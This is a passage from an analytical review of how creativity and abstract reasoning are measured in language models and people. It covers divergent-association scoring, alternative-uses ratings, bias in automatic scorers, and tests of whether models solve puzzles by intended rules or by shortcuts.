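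The result from the second baseline is harder to interpret. It shows that mentioning the test's name can change a model's score, though the model presumably did not become more creative between prompts. The model may have drawn on what its training data contained about the test. Nakajima and colleagues regard the result as a kind of cheating, but the ordinary instructions also ask for words that are as different as possible, and a person who tried harder to do that would not be cheating.

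Another fair objection to the random baseline is that it drew on WordNet, which is full of technical terms that the DAT's rules forbid. The researchers' filter only checked that each word was a single common noun, and some of the random words were very obscure. When the researchers later scored 500 random lists with GloVe, they had to discard 12 because fewer than seven of the words were in GloVe's vocabulary. SBERT reduces the advantage of rare words but does not remove it. Random draws from a few thousand everyday nouns would have been a fairer comparison, and they might not have beaten the best models.

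Still, the objection mostly concerns the size of the problem. Because the formula leaves out appropriateness, it cannot distinguish an inspired list from an arbitrary one.

### Why people are a different case

None of this shows that the DAT is a bad test for people. Race times are a good measure of how fast people run, even though a cyclist would beat all the runners. Similarly, the DAT can still be a good test for people even if an AI outscores them. It would stop being one if some test takers might secretly be using AI.

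People are bad at picking words at random because one word brings related words to mind. The most common answers among the 100,000 participants were *car*, *dog* and *tree*. To score high, a person has to avoid such associations, which is roughly the ability the test was designed to measure. The evidence that it does measure this ability is the correlation between people's DAT scores and their originality on the Alternative Uses Test (AUT). A random number generator's high score does not affect that correlation, which was calculated only from people's scores.

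The defence depends on people taking the test in the ordinary way. Someone who picked words from random pages of a dictionary would get a high score that didn't reflect their creativity. Some visitors to the website have taken the test more than 3,000 times, and their later scores probably reflect practice more than creativity.

Nobody has comparable grounds for ruling out the shortcuts in models. Still, the models don't seem to be answering at random. If their high scores came from chance, raising the temperature, which makes their output more random, should reliably increase the scores, and it doesn't. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that a higher temperature raised GPT-4's scores, whereas Chen and Ding found that it helped other models but not GPT-4. Nakajima and colleagues found that it raised the scores of some model families and lowered those of others. Models also repeat many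 of the same words across separate runs, which would not happen if they were sampling randomly from a dictionary.

So the random baseline shows that a high score alone isn't enough to conclude that a model is creative, but it doesn't show how models get their scores.

### Adding a cue word

Nakajima and colleagues' repair is to measure appropriateness as well as novelty. Their Conditional Divergent Association Task (CDAT) works as follows:

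1. The model gets a cue word and has to name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible but still associated with the cue. For *unity*, Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers included *fragmentation*, *harmony*, *coalition* and *inclusion*. The researchers used 539 different cues.
2. Software measures how appropriate the first seven valid words are. The formula for each word is 100 × (1 + cos(cue, word)), so a word at right angles to the cue gets 100 and a closely related word gets more. The list's appropriateness is the average.
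3. The model has to pass a gate. Across all the cues, its words must be closer to the cue than random nouns are, by a margin that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.
4. If the model passes, its score is its average novelty, which is the DAT formula applied to the same seven words.

All 15 models passed the gate at every temperature. Smaller and cheaper models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, generally scored highest. Larger models gave words that were closer to the cue and less varied. Nakajima and colleagues suggest that the training that makes large models more helpful and safer also makes them more predictable, but they acknowledge that they found only a correlation.

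The cue does make the test harder to pass by chance, since random nouns now fail by definition, but the relevance requirement is weak because it applies to a model's average rather than to each answer. The researchers estimated that 11 lists would have been enough to show that even the weakest model beat random nouns, and they had about 550 lists for each model. A model's answers could therefore be much less relevant than those of any model tested and still pass. Once a model passes, only novelty affects its score.

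In an invented example, related words have a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the cue and 0.35 with one another, while an unrelated word has a similarity of 0.1 with the cue and every other word.

| Seven words given | Appropriateness | Novelty (the CDAT score) |
|---|---|---|
| All related to the cue | 140 | 65 |
| Five related, two random | 131 | 78 |
| All random | 110 | Fails the gate |

Putting two random nouns in every list raises the score by 13 points. Stray words like these could account for some of the small models' lead. Nakajima and colleagues also plot novelty against appropriateness for each model, which is more informative than the single score because readers can see how much appropriateness was lost in gaining novelty.

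There is little human data to compare the models with. Eleven people from the researchers' own circle, none of them a native speaker of English, supplied 99 valid lists for 70 of the cues. When two people answered the same cue, the novelty of one list did not predict the novelty of the other. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory, and they report no correlation between people's CDAT scores and any other measure of creativity. The original DAT has such evidence for people, so in this respect the CDAT is less well validated than the test it was meant to replace.

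The choice of embedding could also change the result. GloVe, SBERT and a third embedding, fastText, ranked the models in nearly the same order on the CDAT, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. BERT, an older relative of SBERT, gave a ranking almost unrelated to theirs. Nakajima and colleagues think this is because BERT's arrows all point in a few similar directions, which makes the angles between them less useful. That explanation is reasonable, but it means researchers have to decide which embeddings to trust before they score creativity.

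Schapiro and colleagues later ran the CDAT on their larger set of models, with 50 cues and temperatures up to 2. Under these conditions the gate did exclude some answers. Qwen3 14B had one of the highest novelty scores but failed the gate at every temperature. The advantage of small models was much less consistent. GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4o by 71.5 to 66.3, in line with the earlier result, but larger GPT-5 models scored higher, with GPT-5 at 69.8, GPT-5 mini at 68.0 and GPT-5 nano at 63.1. The GPT-5.4 models also ranked from largest to smallest.

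They also compared the CDAT with seven benchmarks of creative work, including story writing and scientific ideas. Averaged over three embeddings, the CDAT did not correlate significantly with any of the seven benchmarks, whereas the original DAT correlated with all three creative writing benchmarks.

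## Scoring creativity by human and machine raters

The Alternative Uses Test (AUT) and the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking (TTCT) ask for whole ideas, and researchers want to know whether those ideas are clever as well as unusual. For decades they relied on trained people to judge the answers. Many now use language models trained to reproduce human ratings, because software is faster and cheaper. Whether a chatbot outscores people can depend on who or what rates the answers and on how researchers combine the ratings.

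### From a list of ideas to a score

Besides fluency, flexibility and originality, psychologists can score a list of ideas for elaboration, which is how much detail the ideas contain. Suppose someone suggests using a brick as a doorstop, as a paperweight, and as a printing block with a pattern carved into one face. The list scores 3 for fluency but only 2 for flexibility, because the doorstop and the paperweight both rely on the brick's weight. The printing block would probably score highest for originality and elaboration. However, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CreativityPrism* that the current verbal half of the TTCT no longer scores elaboration.

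The TTCT gives originality points for answers that few people give. For the AUT, researchers often ask raters to judge originality instead. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which at least two raters independently score each idea from 1 to 5, considering how uncommon it is among all the answers, how remote it is from ordinary thinking, and how clever it is.

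The researchers then have to turn many marks into one score per person. Here is an invented example with two people and a brick:

- **Ana** would build a wall (1), prop open a door (2), hold down a tarpaulin (2), keep books upright (2), stand a plant pot on it (2), and carve a pattern into it to print cloth (4).
- **Ben** would warm it in the oven and put it in a cold bed (3), and crumble it to mark out a football pitch (3).

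| Rule | Ana | Ben | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all ideas | 13 | 6 | Ana |
| Mean idea | 2.2 | 3.0 | Ben |
| Best idea | 4 | 3 | Ana |
| Mean of the two best | 3.0 | 3.0 | Tie |

If Ana had run out of time before her last idea, Ben would have won on the best idea by 3 to 2, and Ana would still have won on the sum by 9 to 6.

Adding up the scores for a person's ideas rewards people who keep going, while averaging them penalises anyone who writes down weak ideas along with the good ones. Scoring only the best idea favours people who make many attempts. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) describes a compromise by Paul Silvia and colleagues, in which test takers choose their own two best ideas for the raters to score, so the result also depends on how well they judge their own ideas.

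Real data show the same effects. In Koivisto and Grassini's experiment, each extra idea was associated with a mean rating about 0.09 lower and a best rating about 0.14 higher. This matters for models because they can produce so many ideas without being limited, as people are, by fatigue and working memory (*The paradox of creativity in generative AI*, 2025). Domanti and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave an average total of 43.8 uses for a shoe and a fork, while students with three minutes per object gave 15.6. If one in ten ideas from either the model or the students deserved a 4 or better, 16 ideas would give an 81% chance of at least one such idea, and 44 would give a 99% chance. The model would usually get a higher best rating even if its ideas were no better than the students'.

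Fluency and flexibility scores are also not useful for comparing models when nearly every model gets full marks. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tested models on reusing and improving objects, average fluency and flexibility scores were close to the maximum of 5. Only originality separated the models clearly, with averages from 2.95 to 4.35.

Researchers can match the number of ideas from people and models, but whether they should depends on what they want to claim. Extra ideas help someone who needs a slogan and has a tool that suggests 44, but they complicate a test of whether the model's typical idea is more original than a person's.

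### The first comparisons with GPT-4

Guzik, Byrge and Gilde (2023), in *The originality of machines*, gave GPT-4 the verbal half of the TTCT eight times and gave the same test to 24 students. Assistants copied out GPT-4's answers by hand so that they would look like the students' answers to the scorers at Scholastic Testing Service, which scores the test commercially. The scorers did not know that AI had completed any of the tests, as Guzik (2023) later confirmed in *AI scores in the top percentile of creative thinking*. All eight GPT-4 tests scored in the top 1% for fluency and originality, compared with 2,718 people at college level or above. The 24 students averaged around the 60th percentile on both.

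The scorers rejected irrelevant answers, a minimal check on appropriateness, but did not score how well an idea would work. The students had to keep to the usual time limits, while GPT-4 was limited only by the number of answers the test accepts, up to 184 over six activities. *Beyond Cognitive Support* (2026) explains that some researchers divide originality scores by fluency, the number of ideas, because the two tend to rise together, but Guzik and colleagues compared totals.

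The number of answers GPT-4 gave doesn't fully explain its advantage. One activity asks what would follow from an impossible event, such as all children becoming giants for one day a week. The scorers counted 95% of GPT-4's answers as original, compared with 24% of the students'. Giving more answers would not by itself raise that percentage. On the other hand, GPT-4 was not significantly more flexible than the students on three of the six activities, even though it gave significantly more answers on all six.

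Koivisto and Grassini's AUT experiment, also from 2023, did limit the number and length of the chatbots' ideas. Its raters, who also worked blind, were told to put novelty above usefulness but to give a 1 to anything confusing or illogical, so an answer had to make sense but earned nothing extra for being practical.

The chatbots' best idea for each object averaged 3.61, and people's averaged 3.18. Part of the difference came from people who barely managed the task. A person's best idea scored below 2 in 7% of attempts, and a chatbot's never did. But the chatbots still led when Koivisto and Grassini left out the lowest-scoring people.

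Hubert and colleagues used no human raters when they compared GPT-4 with 151 people. They ran one GPT-4 session for each person and asked it for the same number of ideas as that person had given. Software then measured the semantic distance between each use and the object:

| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Rope | 0.68 | 0.79 |

In Hubert and colleagues' study, people's uses for a fork scored as high as GPT-4's uses for a rope, so changing the object could matter as much as changing the test taker. The researchers discarded answers that made no sense as a use, under 1% of the total, but did not otherwise check whether answers were appropriate. They acknowledge that GPT-4's ideas could be "vastly inferior" to people's in appropriateness.

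Answer length was also unrestricted. GPT-4 averaged 15.5 words on the elaboration measure, while people averaged 3.4. Adding "DIY" was enough to raise a distance score in Koivisto and Grassini's data, so failing to control for a difference of about twelve words is a serious flaw.

### Newer comparisons

In *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025) repeated Koivisto and Grassini's experiment with 100 new participants. Half had the original 30 seconds, which is very little time to think of uses for an object such as a candle and type them in. The rest had two minutes and were told that quantity mattered as well as quality. The raters did not know which answers came from chatbots, and the researchers shortened the chatbots' longer answers to a few words.

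When people had 30 seconds, their best ideas scored lower than the chatbots'. When they had two minutes and the new instructions, the best ideas did not differ significantly. The chatbots had the higher average in both versions. Because the researchers changed the time and the instructions together, they can't tell which change helped. But the way they tested people clearly contributed to the original gap in best ideas.

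*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) first reported the experiment in which GPT-4o produced 44 ideas per session. The experiment compared the model with 81 psychology students, who spoke their answers aloud, so typing speed did not limit them. Two trained raters scored the ideas for originality without knowing their source. The researchers used these same scores to split the students into a more original half, which averaged 2.11, and a less original half, which averaged 1.96. GPT-4o averaged 1.99.

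These differences are statistically significant but tiny, and 94% of marks were a 2. The midpoint of the two halves is about 2.04, so GPT-4o was roughly level with the average student. One could easily report the same result as "AI beats half of people" or "creative people still beat AI".

In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026), raters judged new ideas from people and from several models, including OpenAI's o3. They found the models' ideas more original, more useful and more worth investing in, but less feasible. Encouraging people to borrow from an unrelated field raised their originality score from 2.57 to 2.93, still below the models' overall score. Appropriateness therefore also has separate parts, since an idea can be useful if it works but hard to carry out.

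The meta-analysis *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pools the results of 28 studies with 8,214 participants in total. On average, people scored about a twentieth of a standard deviation higher than AI, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The studies varied in their tasks, models and participants, so AI and people may still perform differently on any given test. Many of the models were old, and newer ones may score higher.

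### Expert panels and agreement between raters

In 1982, the social psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed another way to judge creative work, the consensual assessment technique. People who know a field, such as poets for poems, rate the works independently, using their own sense of what is creative instead of a scoring guide. If they largely agree, researchers use each work's average rating as its creativity score. The technique suits finished work better than a list of uses for a brick, because experts can judge the whole piece.

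Byrge, Guzik and Gilde (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the creative process*, used a modified version with a scoring guide. They entered three GPT-4o submissions in an international problem-solving competition alongside 68 teams of pupils in grades 7 to 9. Each entry proposed an action plan for a problem raised by AI. Trained evaluators, who did not know about the GPT-4o entries, gave them an average of 8.8 out of 10 for effectiveness and 7.6 for creative strength, compared with 4.8 and 5.0 for the pupils' entries.

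The second difference was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.064), and Byrge and colleagues suggest that this may point to a creative weakness in the model. I doubt it, because a lead of 2.6 points out of 10 is large and three entries are too few to measure it precisely. Another of their analyses gave p = 0.011. The experiment's main weakness is that it lacks a demanding comparison group, since the pupils were roughly 12 to 15 years old.

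Reports of how well raters agree vary widely. Koivisto and Grassini report 0.88 to 0.93, Domanti and colleagues report 0.93, and Carolus and colleagues report only 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement in each case. Part of the contrast comes from what the figures describe. Koivisto and Grassini's is the reliability of six raters' *average*, and averaging cancels out many individual quirks. A standard formula converts the reliability R of an average of k raters into that of one rater:

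r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

With six raters and R = 0.90, r is 0.90 / (6 − 4.5) = 0.60, so a single rater in that experiment was much less dependable than the published figure suggests. Koivisto and Grassini also averaged each rater's marks over all the ideas a person gave for an object before checking agreement. Carolus and colleagues compared marks for individual ideas, where agreement is harder to reach. Domanti and colleagues' two raters had trained intensively until they agreed with each other and with experts.

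In Carolus and colleagues' data, raters also agreed less about the chatbots' answers (0.30) than about people's (0.48). For the uses the chatbots suggested for a box, a related measure was −0.05, so the raters agreed no better than chance. They may have had no shared standard for judging such answers. But agreement figures also fall when the answers are all about equally good, because there are few differences to agree on. The chatbots gave fewer nonsensical answers than people did (91 against 156), so their answers may have been more alike in quality.

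Raters can agree with one another and still judge originality poorly if they share the same biases. Guzik and colleagues cite one experiment in which people undervalued highly original ideas, and another in which people preferred ideas that were easy to understand and fitted social norms.

Knowing the source of an answer can also affect its score. Hubert and colleagues cite experiments in which people thought more highly of artworks when they believed a person had made them. The effect could be smaller for answers such as uses for a fork, but it is still a good reason to hide the source, as all the human-rated AUT and TTCT comparisons above did. Even with the source hidden, a rater who sees hundreds of three-word answers mixed with polished sentences may well guess from the style where the sentences came from.

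### Scorers trained on human ratings

Peter Organisciak and colleagues built the best-known automatic scorer, Ocsai, in 2023. They further trained GPT-3, an older language model, on 27,217 AUT answers that people had rated. Given an object and a new answer, Ocsai predicts the rating a person would give. According to Domanti and colleagues, its scores correlated with human ratings at up to 0.81, compared with 0.20 for semantic distance. A newer scorer, CLAUS, was trained on 136,621 rated answers in 12 languages.

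These are good results for anyone who wants to mark thousands of students' answers, but the scorers can be fragile. *S-DAT* (2025) describes research in which subtle changes to an answer's meaning shifted its score drastically.

Researchers can also ask a chatbot for a rating without special training. The 2025 version of *CreativityPrism* used GPT-4.1 as the judge and gave it 20 human-written uses for the same object, each with a human rating, before it scored a new one. GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4, the judge in the method the researchers were following, because GPT-4 failed their check of whether a model could stand in for one of their human annotators.

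Using different scorers for people and models causes problems. *A Systematic Assessment of OpenAI o1-Preview for Higher Order Thinking in Education* (2024) used Ocsai to score the model's AUT answers. A later article on the same model, *Comparative evaluation of OpenAI O1 and human performance in higher order cognition* (2025), takes its human average of 1.74 from another study, in which trained experts rated 68 students. Ocsai and human experts may both score from 1 to 5, but they apply the scale differently. In Domanti and colleagues' data, the students' answers averaged about 2.0 from human raters and about 2.7 from Ocsai. Scoring the model with Ocsai and people with human raters could therefore inflate the model's relative score by more than half a point.

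### Whether the scorers work on machine answers

Ocsai and CLAUS learned from people's answers, and the patterns in those answers may not hold in a model's. For example, a person who describes a use for a fork in fifteen words has often thought of something unusual that needs explaining. A scorer could therefore learn to treat length as a sign of originality and overrate chatbots, which explain even dull ideas at length.

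Domanti and colleagues tested this with the 4,813 answers from their experiment. They gave the full answers to Ocsai, to CLAUS and to GPT-4o, which had the same instructions as the human raters. Then they cut each answer down to its core idea and scored it again. An answer that begins "Portable Zen Garden" and goes on to explain how to fill a shoe with sand and pebbles would become just "Portable Zen Garden". These are the average scores, with the students divided into halves separately for each scorer:

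| Scorer | GPT-4o's ideas | Less original students | More original students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters, full answers | 1.99 | 1.96 | 2.11 |
| Ocsai, full answers | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.70 |
| Ocsai, core ideas | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.80 |
| CLAUS, full answers | 3.31 | 2.96 | 3.09 |
| CLAUS, core ideas | 3.02 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| GPT-4o, full answers | 3.49 | 2.37 | 3.07 |
| GPT-4o, core ideas | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.78 |

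For full answers, all three automatic scorers ranked GPT-4o above both groups of students, while the human raters ranked it between them. For only the core ideas, all three automatic scorers ranked the more original group of students first, although Ocsai's difference was only marginally significant. The scores GPT-4o gave its own ideas fell by 1.43 points without the explanations.

Domanti and colleagues conclude that machine answers' scoring advantage disappeared once they controlled for elaboration. That fits the scores from CLAUS and GPT-4o better than those from Ocsai. Under Ocsai, the lead of GPT-4o's answers shrank only from 0.21 to 0.14, averaged across the two halves of the students. Earlier research on Ocsai is also mixed. Tang and colleagues found that controlling for length greatly reduced the advantage Ocsai gave to answers that people had written with ChatGPT's help. Arora and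 colleagues scored only core ideas, and Ocsai still rated three chatbots above students.

Shortening answers can also bias the scores, because detail sometimes makes an idea clever or workable, which is why Torrance originally gave marks for elaboration. The human raters never saw the shortened ideas, so we don't know whether they would have changed their marks too.

Domanti and colleagues call the pattern a self-preference bias, a model's tendency to favour text like its own. Their data can't distinguish this from a general preference for long, polished answers, because GPT-4o wrote all the machine answers. CLAUS also favoured GPT-4o's answers, although it uses XLM-RoBERTa, a model outside the GPT family. A proper test would have models from several families write answers and score one another's.

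The correlation between Ocsai's scores and the human ratings also fell, from 0.59 for the students' answers to 0.28 for all the answers together, nearly three-quarters of which were GPT-4o's. Some of that drop is probably statistical, since human ratings of GPT-4o's ideas varied very little and left Ocsai few differences to predict. The change in ranking is stronger evidence of a problem, because low variation would not push GPT-4o's average above the students'.

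Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, examined how originality scores from CLAUS relate to how far an idea departs from the usual clusters of answers. Uses for a brick tend to cluster around building things and weighing things down, so making dye from a crushed brick is a large departure. People's ideas scored higher the further they departed from the clusters (standardised slope 0.45), but GPT-5-mini's did not (−0.11). When the researchers replaced GPT-5-mini with 66 different models and tested only uses for a brick, the slopes were 0.66 for people and −0.01 for the models.

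A high CLAUS score therefore indicates that a person has moved beyond the usual ideas, but it does not indicate this for a model. Moon and colleagues suggest that models can vary their wording enough to earn high scores while repeating a small set of ideas. No human raters scored the models' answers for comparison, so the analysis does not show that CLAUS scored them wrongly. A model's idea might also be clever even if it is similar to the others. Still, we would expect this result if CLAUS lacked measurement invariance between people and models.

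Researchers can check automatic scores for bias by having people rate a sample of each model's answers without knowing the source. How much scorer bias matters depends on the comparison. A scorer that adds the same amount to every machine answer can still rank models correctly, but its scores can't be used to tell whether models beat people. Hou and colleagues compare only models, and find that the largest commercial ones have no significant advantage in divergent thinking over smaller open ones. A general bias towards machine text would not affect that result much, but a bias towards the judge's own model family could, because GPT-4.1 scored GPT models along with their competitors.

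## Whether right answers come from the intended rule

Reasoning tests avoid many of the problems with raters, because each item has an answer key. But a right answer is evidence of a skill only if the solver used that skill to get it. A child who answers "4" to 2 × 2 might know how to multiply, or might have added the numbers. Asking for 3 × 2 would help show which. Researchers can check models in the same way, by changing an item so that the intended method and the likely shortcut give different answers.

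### Answer options that give the solution away

RAVEN is a large set of computer-made puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, released in 2019 for training and testing neural networks. Each puzzle has eight answer options, and the software made the wrong ones by changing a feature of the right one. Suppose that the right answer is a large black circle and that, to keep things short, there are only four options:

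- large black circle
- small black circle
- large white circle
- large black square

Most of the options are large, most are black and most are circles, so picking the most common size, colour and shape gives the right answer without looking at the puzzle. Sheng Hu and colleagues later showed that neural networks trained on the options alone chose correctly far more often than the one time in eight expected from guessing.

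The corrected version, I-RAVEN, balances the answer options. With two sizes, two colours and two shapes, for example, the eight options can be the eight possible combinations, so each feature appears in exactly four of them and counting features no longer helps. A person who does a few dozen puzzles without feedback is unlikely to find the shortcut in the original, but a network can learn it from thousands of marked examples.

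### One puzzle in two alphabets

The shortcut in RAVEN is known, but with language models researchers usually have to guess what the shortcut might be. The most common guess is that the model relies on having seen similar puzzles in training. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this with counterfactual tasks, which need the same reasoning as a familiar task but under unfamiliar conditions. A solver with a general method should do about as well on both versions. GPT-4 and three other models beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did worse than on the familiar ones, so their skill seemed to be partly general and partly tied to the familiar conditions.

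Letter-string puzzles are easy to alter like this, because the tester can give the solver a new alphabet. One experiment described below used a shuffled alphabet that starts with *x y l k w b* and has *t n j r q a h* in the middle.

Here is the same puzzle in both alphabets:

| | Ordinary alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Example | a b c d → a b c e | x y l k → x y l w |
| Question | i j k l → ? | t n j r → ? |
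| Replace the last letter with the next one | i j k m | t n j q |
| Same, but using the ordinary alphabet from habit | i j k m | t n j s |

In the ordinary alphabet, the last two rows have the same answer. In the shuffled alphabet, *q* comes after *r*, so a solver who answers *s* has reverted to the ordinary order.

The shuffled puzzle also takes more work, because the solver has to look up each letter. A lower score could come from that extra work rather than from not having the rule, so researchers need to give the altered puzzles to people too.

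### The dispute over GPT-3 and GPT-4

The dispute began when Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3 with 57 students on letter-string puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 1.76 times the students' odds. If the students had been right half the time, GPT-3 would have been right 64% of the time. The types of puzzle that were hard for students also tended to be hard for GPT-3 (a correlation of 0.70). GPT-3 also beat 40 students on digit matrices, a text version of Raven's puzzles that the researchers had invented. They concluded that large language models had acquired a general ability to solve new analogy problems without training on them.

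Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that letter-string puzzles were already on the internet. They used the shuffled alphabet above and also doubled the step, so that *x y l k* became *x y l b*. The 121 students did about as well on these as on the original puzzles. GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six puzzle types. It did much better on the other two, deleting a repeated letter and putting letters in order, which don't require producing a letter that isn't already in the string.

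Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the alphabet used in the puzzles by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or by replacing the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed fairly level as the alphabet changed, while the models' accuracy fell. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. When a puzzle added three complications, such as a reversed target string, people got only 26% right and GPT-4 got 20%.

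In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier version of Lewis and Mitchell's paper. They argued that the models could find the rule but had trouble with the counting needed to locate letters in an unfamiliar list. To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to find each letter's position. Its accuracy was then statistically indistinguishable from that of about 200 people, but it still got 50 of 120 puzzles wrong. On one puzzle type, it usually did not use code to check the size of the step, and it got nine out of ten wrong. A new shuffled alphabet gave nearly the same results, so GPT-4 had probably not memorised the answers.

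The researchers also let GPT-4 with code reason in writing first, but told GPT-4 without code to give only its answer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the written reasoning. A third condition, with written reasoning but no code, would have separated the two effects.

Lewis and Mitchell's results also suggest that counting is not the whole explanation. When they asked directly which letter came next in a shuffled alphabet, the models usually answered correctly. GPT-4 also had trouble with digit matrices, which involve no alphabet, when the researchers moved the gap from the bottom right corner to other positions. Its accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people scored 72% on the original version and 77% on the altered one. This may be because the answer to a gap in the last position is the next thing in the text, which is what a language model learns to predict.

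I think Webb and colleagues are right that a solver can know the rule and still fail because it lacks another skill, just as a good mathematician can make arithmetic mistakes. But their experiment doesn't show how much of the drop is due to difficulty with counting, and GPT-4's trouble with the moved gap needs a different explanation.

All of these models are old. Reasoning models from 2025 and 2026 work through a problem at length before answering, which may be enough to handle a shuffled alphabet, but no published study seems to have tested them on these puzzles. The nearest evidence is in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). Researchers usually give ARC-AGI grids to language models as digits that stand for colours. Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols, such as *!* for 0 and *?* for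 1, and ran GPT-5.2 twice on each version. Its average accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

They call this experiment preliminary and suggest that GPT-5.2 had become too used to the digits in training. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for models to read. Lewis and Mitchell's results are weak evidence against that, since swapping digits for symbols in their matrices barely changed GPT-4's accuracy (81% and 79%), but those grids were much smaller.

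### Asking models for the rule

Altered items reveal a shortcut only if the alteration breaks it. Another approach is to ask the solver to state the rule. Beger and colleagues did this with ConceptARC, a set of ARC-AGI-style puzzles that Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). The puzzles, which have 480 test grids in total, cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", and their makers meant them to be easy for people.

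Beger and colleagues gave the puzzles to three reasoning models from 2025, as text and as images, and asked for a rule and a finished grid. They then sorted the rules by hand, calling a rule intended if it used the concept the puzzle was about, unintended if it fitted the examples but missed the concept, and incorrect if it did not fit the examples. When four people independently sorted the same 192 rules, each pair agreed on about 85% of them.

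In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. A person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted the examples by coincidence but gave the wrong grid on the test. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 found the numbers that appeared least often and picked the second smallest, which happened to be right.

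The table compares how often each model produced the right grid with how often it stated the intended rule, whether or not the grid was right. The models could run Python code in all these tests. For text, I calculated the rule percentages from the published breakdown.

| | Right grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57.5% |
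| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When tasks were given as text, o3 scored about 20 points higher than Claude but stated the intended rule no more often. o3 stated an unintended rule for 21% of its correct grids and an incorrect rule for 6%. Claude more often stated the intended rule but produced a wrong grid. It stated the intended rule for 30% of its wrong grids. Some of those grids were wrong only because they were in the wrong format.

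When the tasks were shown as images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. Low scores on the image version therefore understate how often the models found the intended rule, while o3's high score on the text version overstates how often it did.

### Whether people take shortcuts too

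Counting shortcuts against models would be unfair if people used them just as often. Beger and colleagues had rules given by participants in the original ConceptARC study, who saw the puzzles as images and got 73% of the grids right. About 7% of the participants' correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 27% of o3's when it received the puzzles as text.

The researchers could not classify another 19% of the human rules, often because they were unclear, so we don't know the size of the gap between people and o3 very precisely. Excluding those rules raises the human figure from 7% to 9%. If all of them had missed the concept, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's, though that seems unlikely. The original study also collected no rules for wrong grids.

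People and models also had different shortcuts available. Someone who sees red and blue squares can't sort them by colour number. People might do so if they had to solve the puzzles as rows of digits, but nobody has tested this. The text format probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because 30% of o3's right grids on the image version also came with an unintended or incorrect rule. However, o3 could run image-processing code, which may have turned the colours back into numbers.

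On letter strings, people's mistakes look more like the models'. One of Webb and colleagues' puzzles uses the shuffled alphabet above:

x k l y w → x y l k w

h r q a j → ?

The answer key gives *j r q a h*, which puts the letters in alphabetical order. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives *h a q r j*. Webb and colleagues found that 46% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. These answers count as wrong only because the puzzle's designers intended a different rule.

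An unintended rule can be a good reading of two or three examples, and it matters mainly because it may stop working on the next one. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,600 new puzzles that had ten test grids each, where the original ConceptARC had three. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open models tested, got 63% of the grids right, but it solved all ten grids on only 23% of the puzzles and at least one on 93%. If it had found a reliable rule for some puzzles and nothing for the others, it would have solved all ten on about 63%.

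Shortcuts that work on only some grids would produce this pattern. So would careless mistakes, since a solver who applies the right rule with 90% accuracy on each grid gets all ten right only 35% of the time. The experiment had no human participants, so we don't know how often people would get all ten right.

Having only three examples per puzzle probably contributes as well. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the examples from these puzzles. It solved all ten grids on 2% of puzzles with three examples per puzzle, and on 58% with 24.

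### Whether the stated rule is the rule used

A model might produce a grid in one way and then describe a different rule, so its stated rule may be poor evidence of how it got the answer. Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in 92% to 98% of cases with text, and about as often with images.

If a model gives an unusual wrong grid and its rule leads to exactly that grid, the rule probably influenced the answer. A match between rule and grid is much weaker evidence when the grid is right, because the intended rule and a shortcut can both lead to the right answer. Claude's grid for the middle colour, for example, would have matched either rule.

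The stated rules also changed from one attempt to the next. When the researchers ran 48 test items three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time for only about 55% of them. People's rules are open to similar doubts, since people may tidy up their reasoning when they explain it afterwards.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, asked models to use a rule in several ways instead of only stating it. For each of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, a model had to do five things:

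1. write a program that carries out the rule
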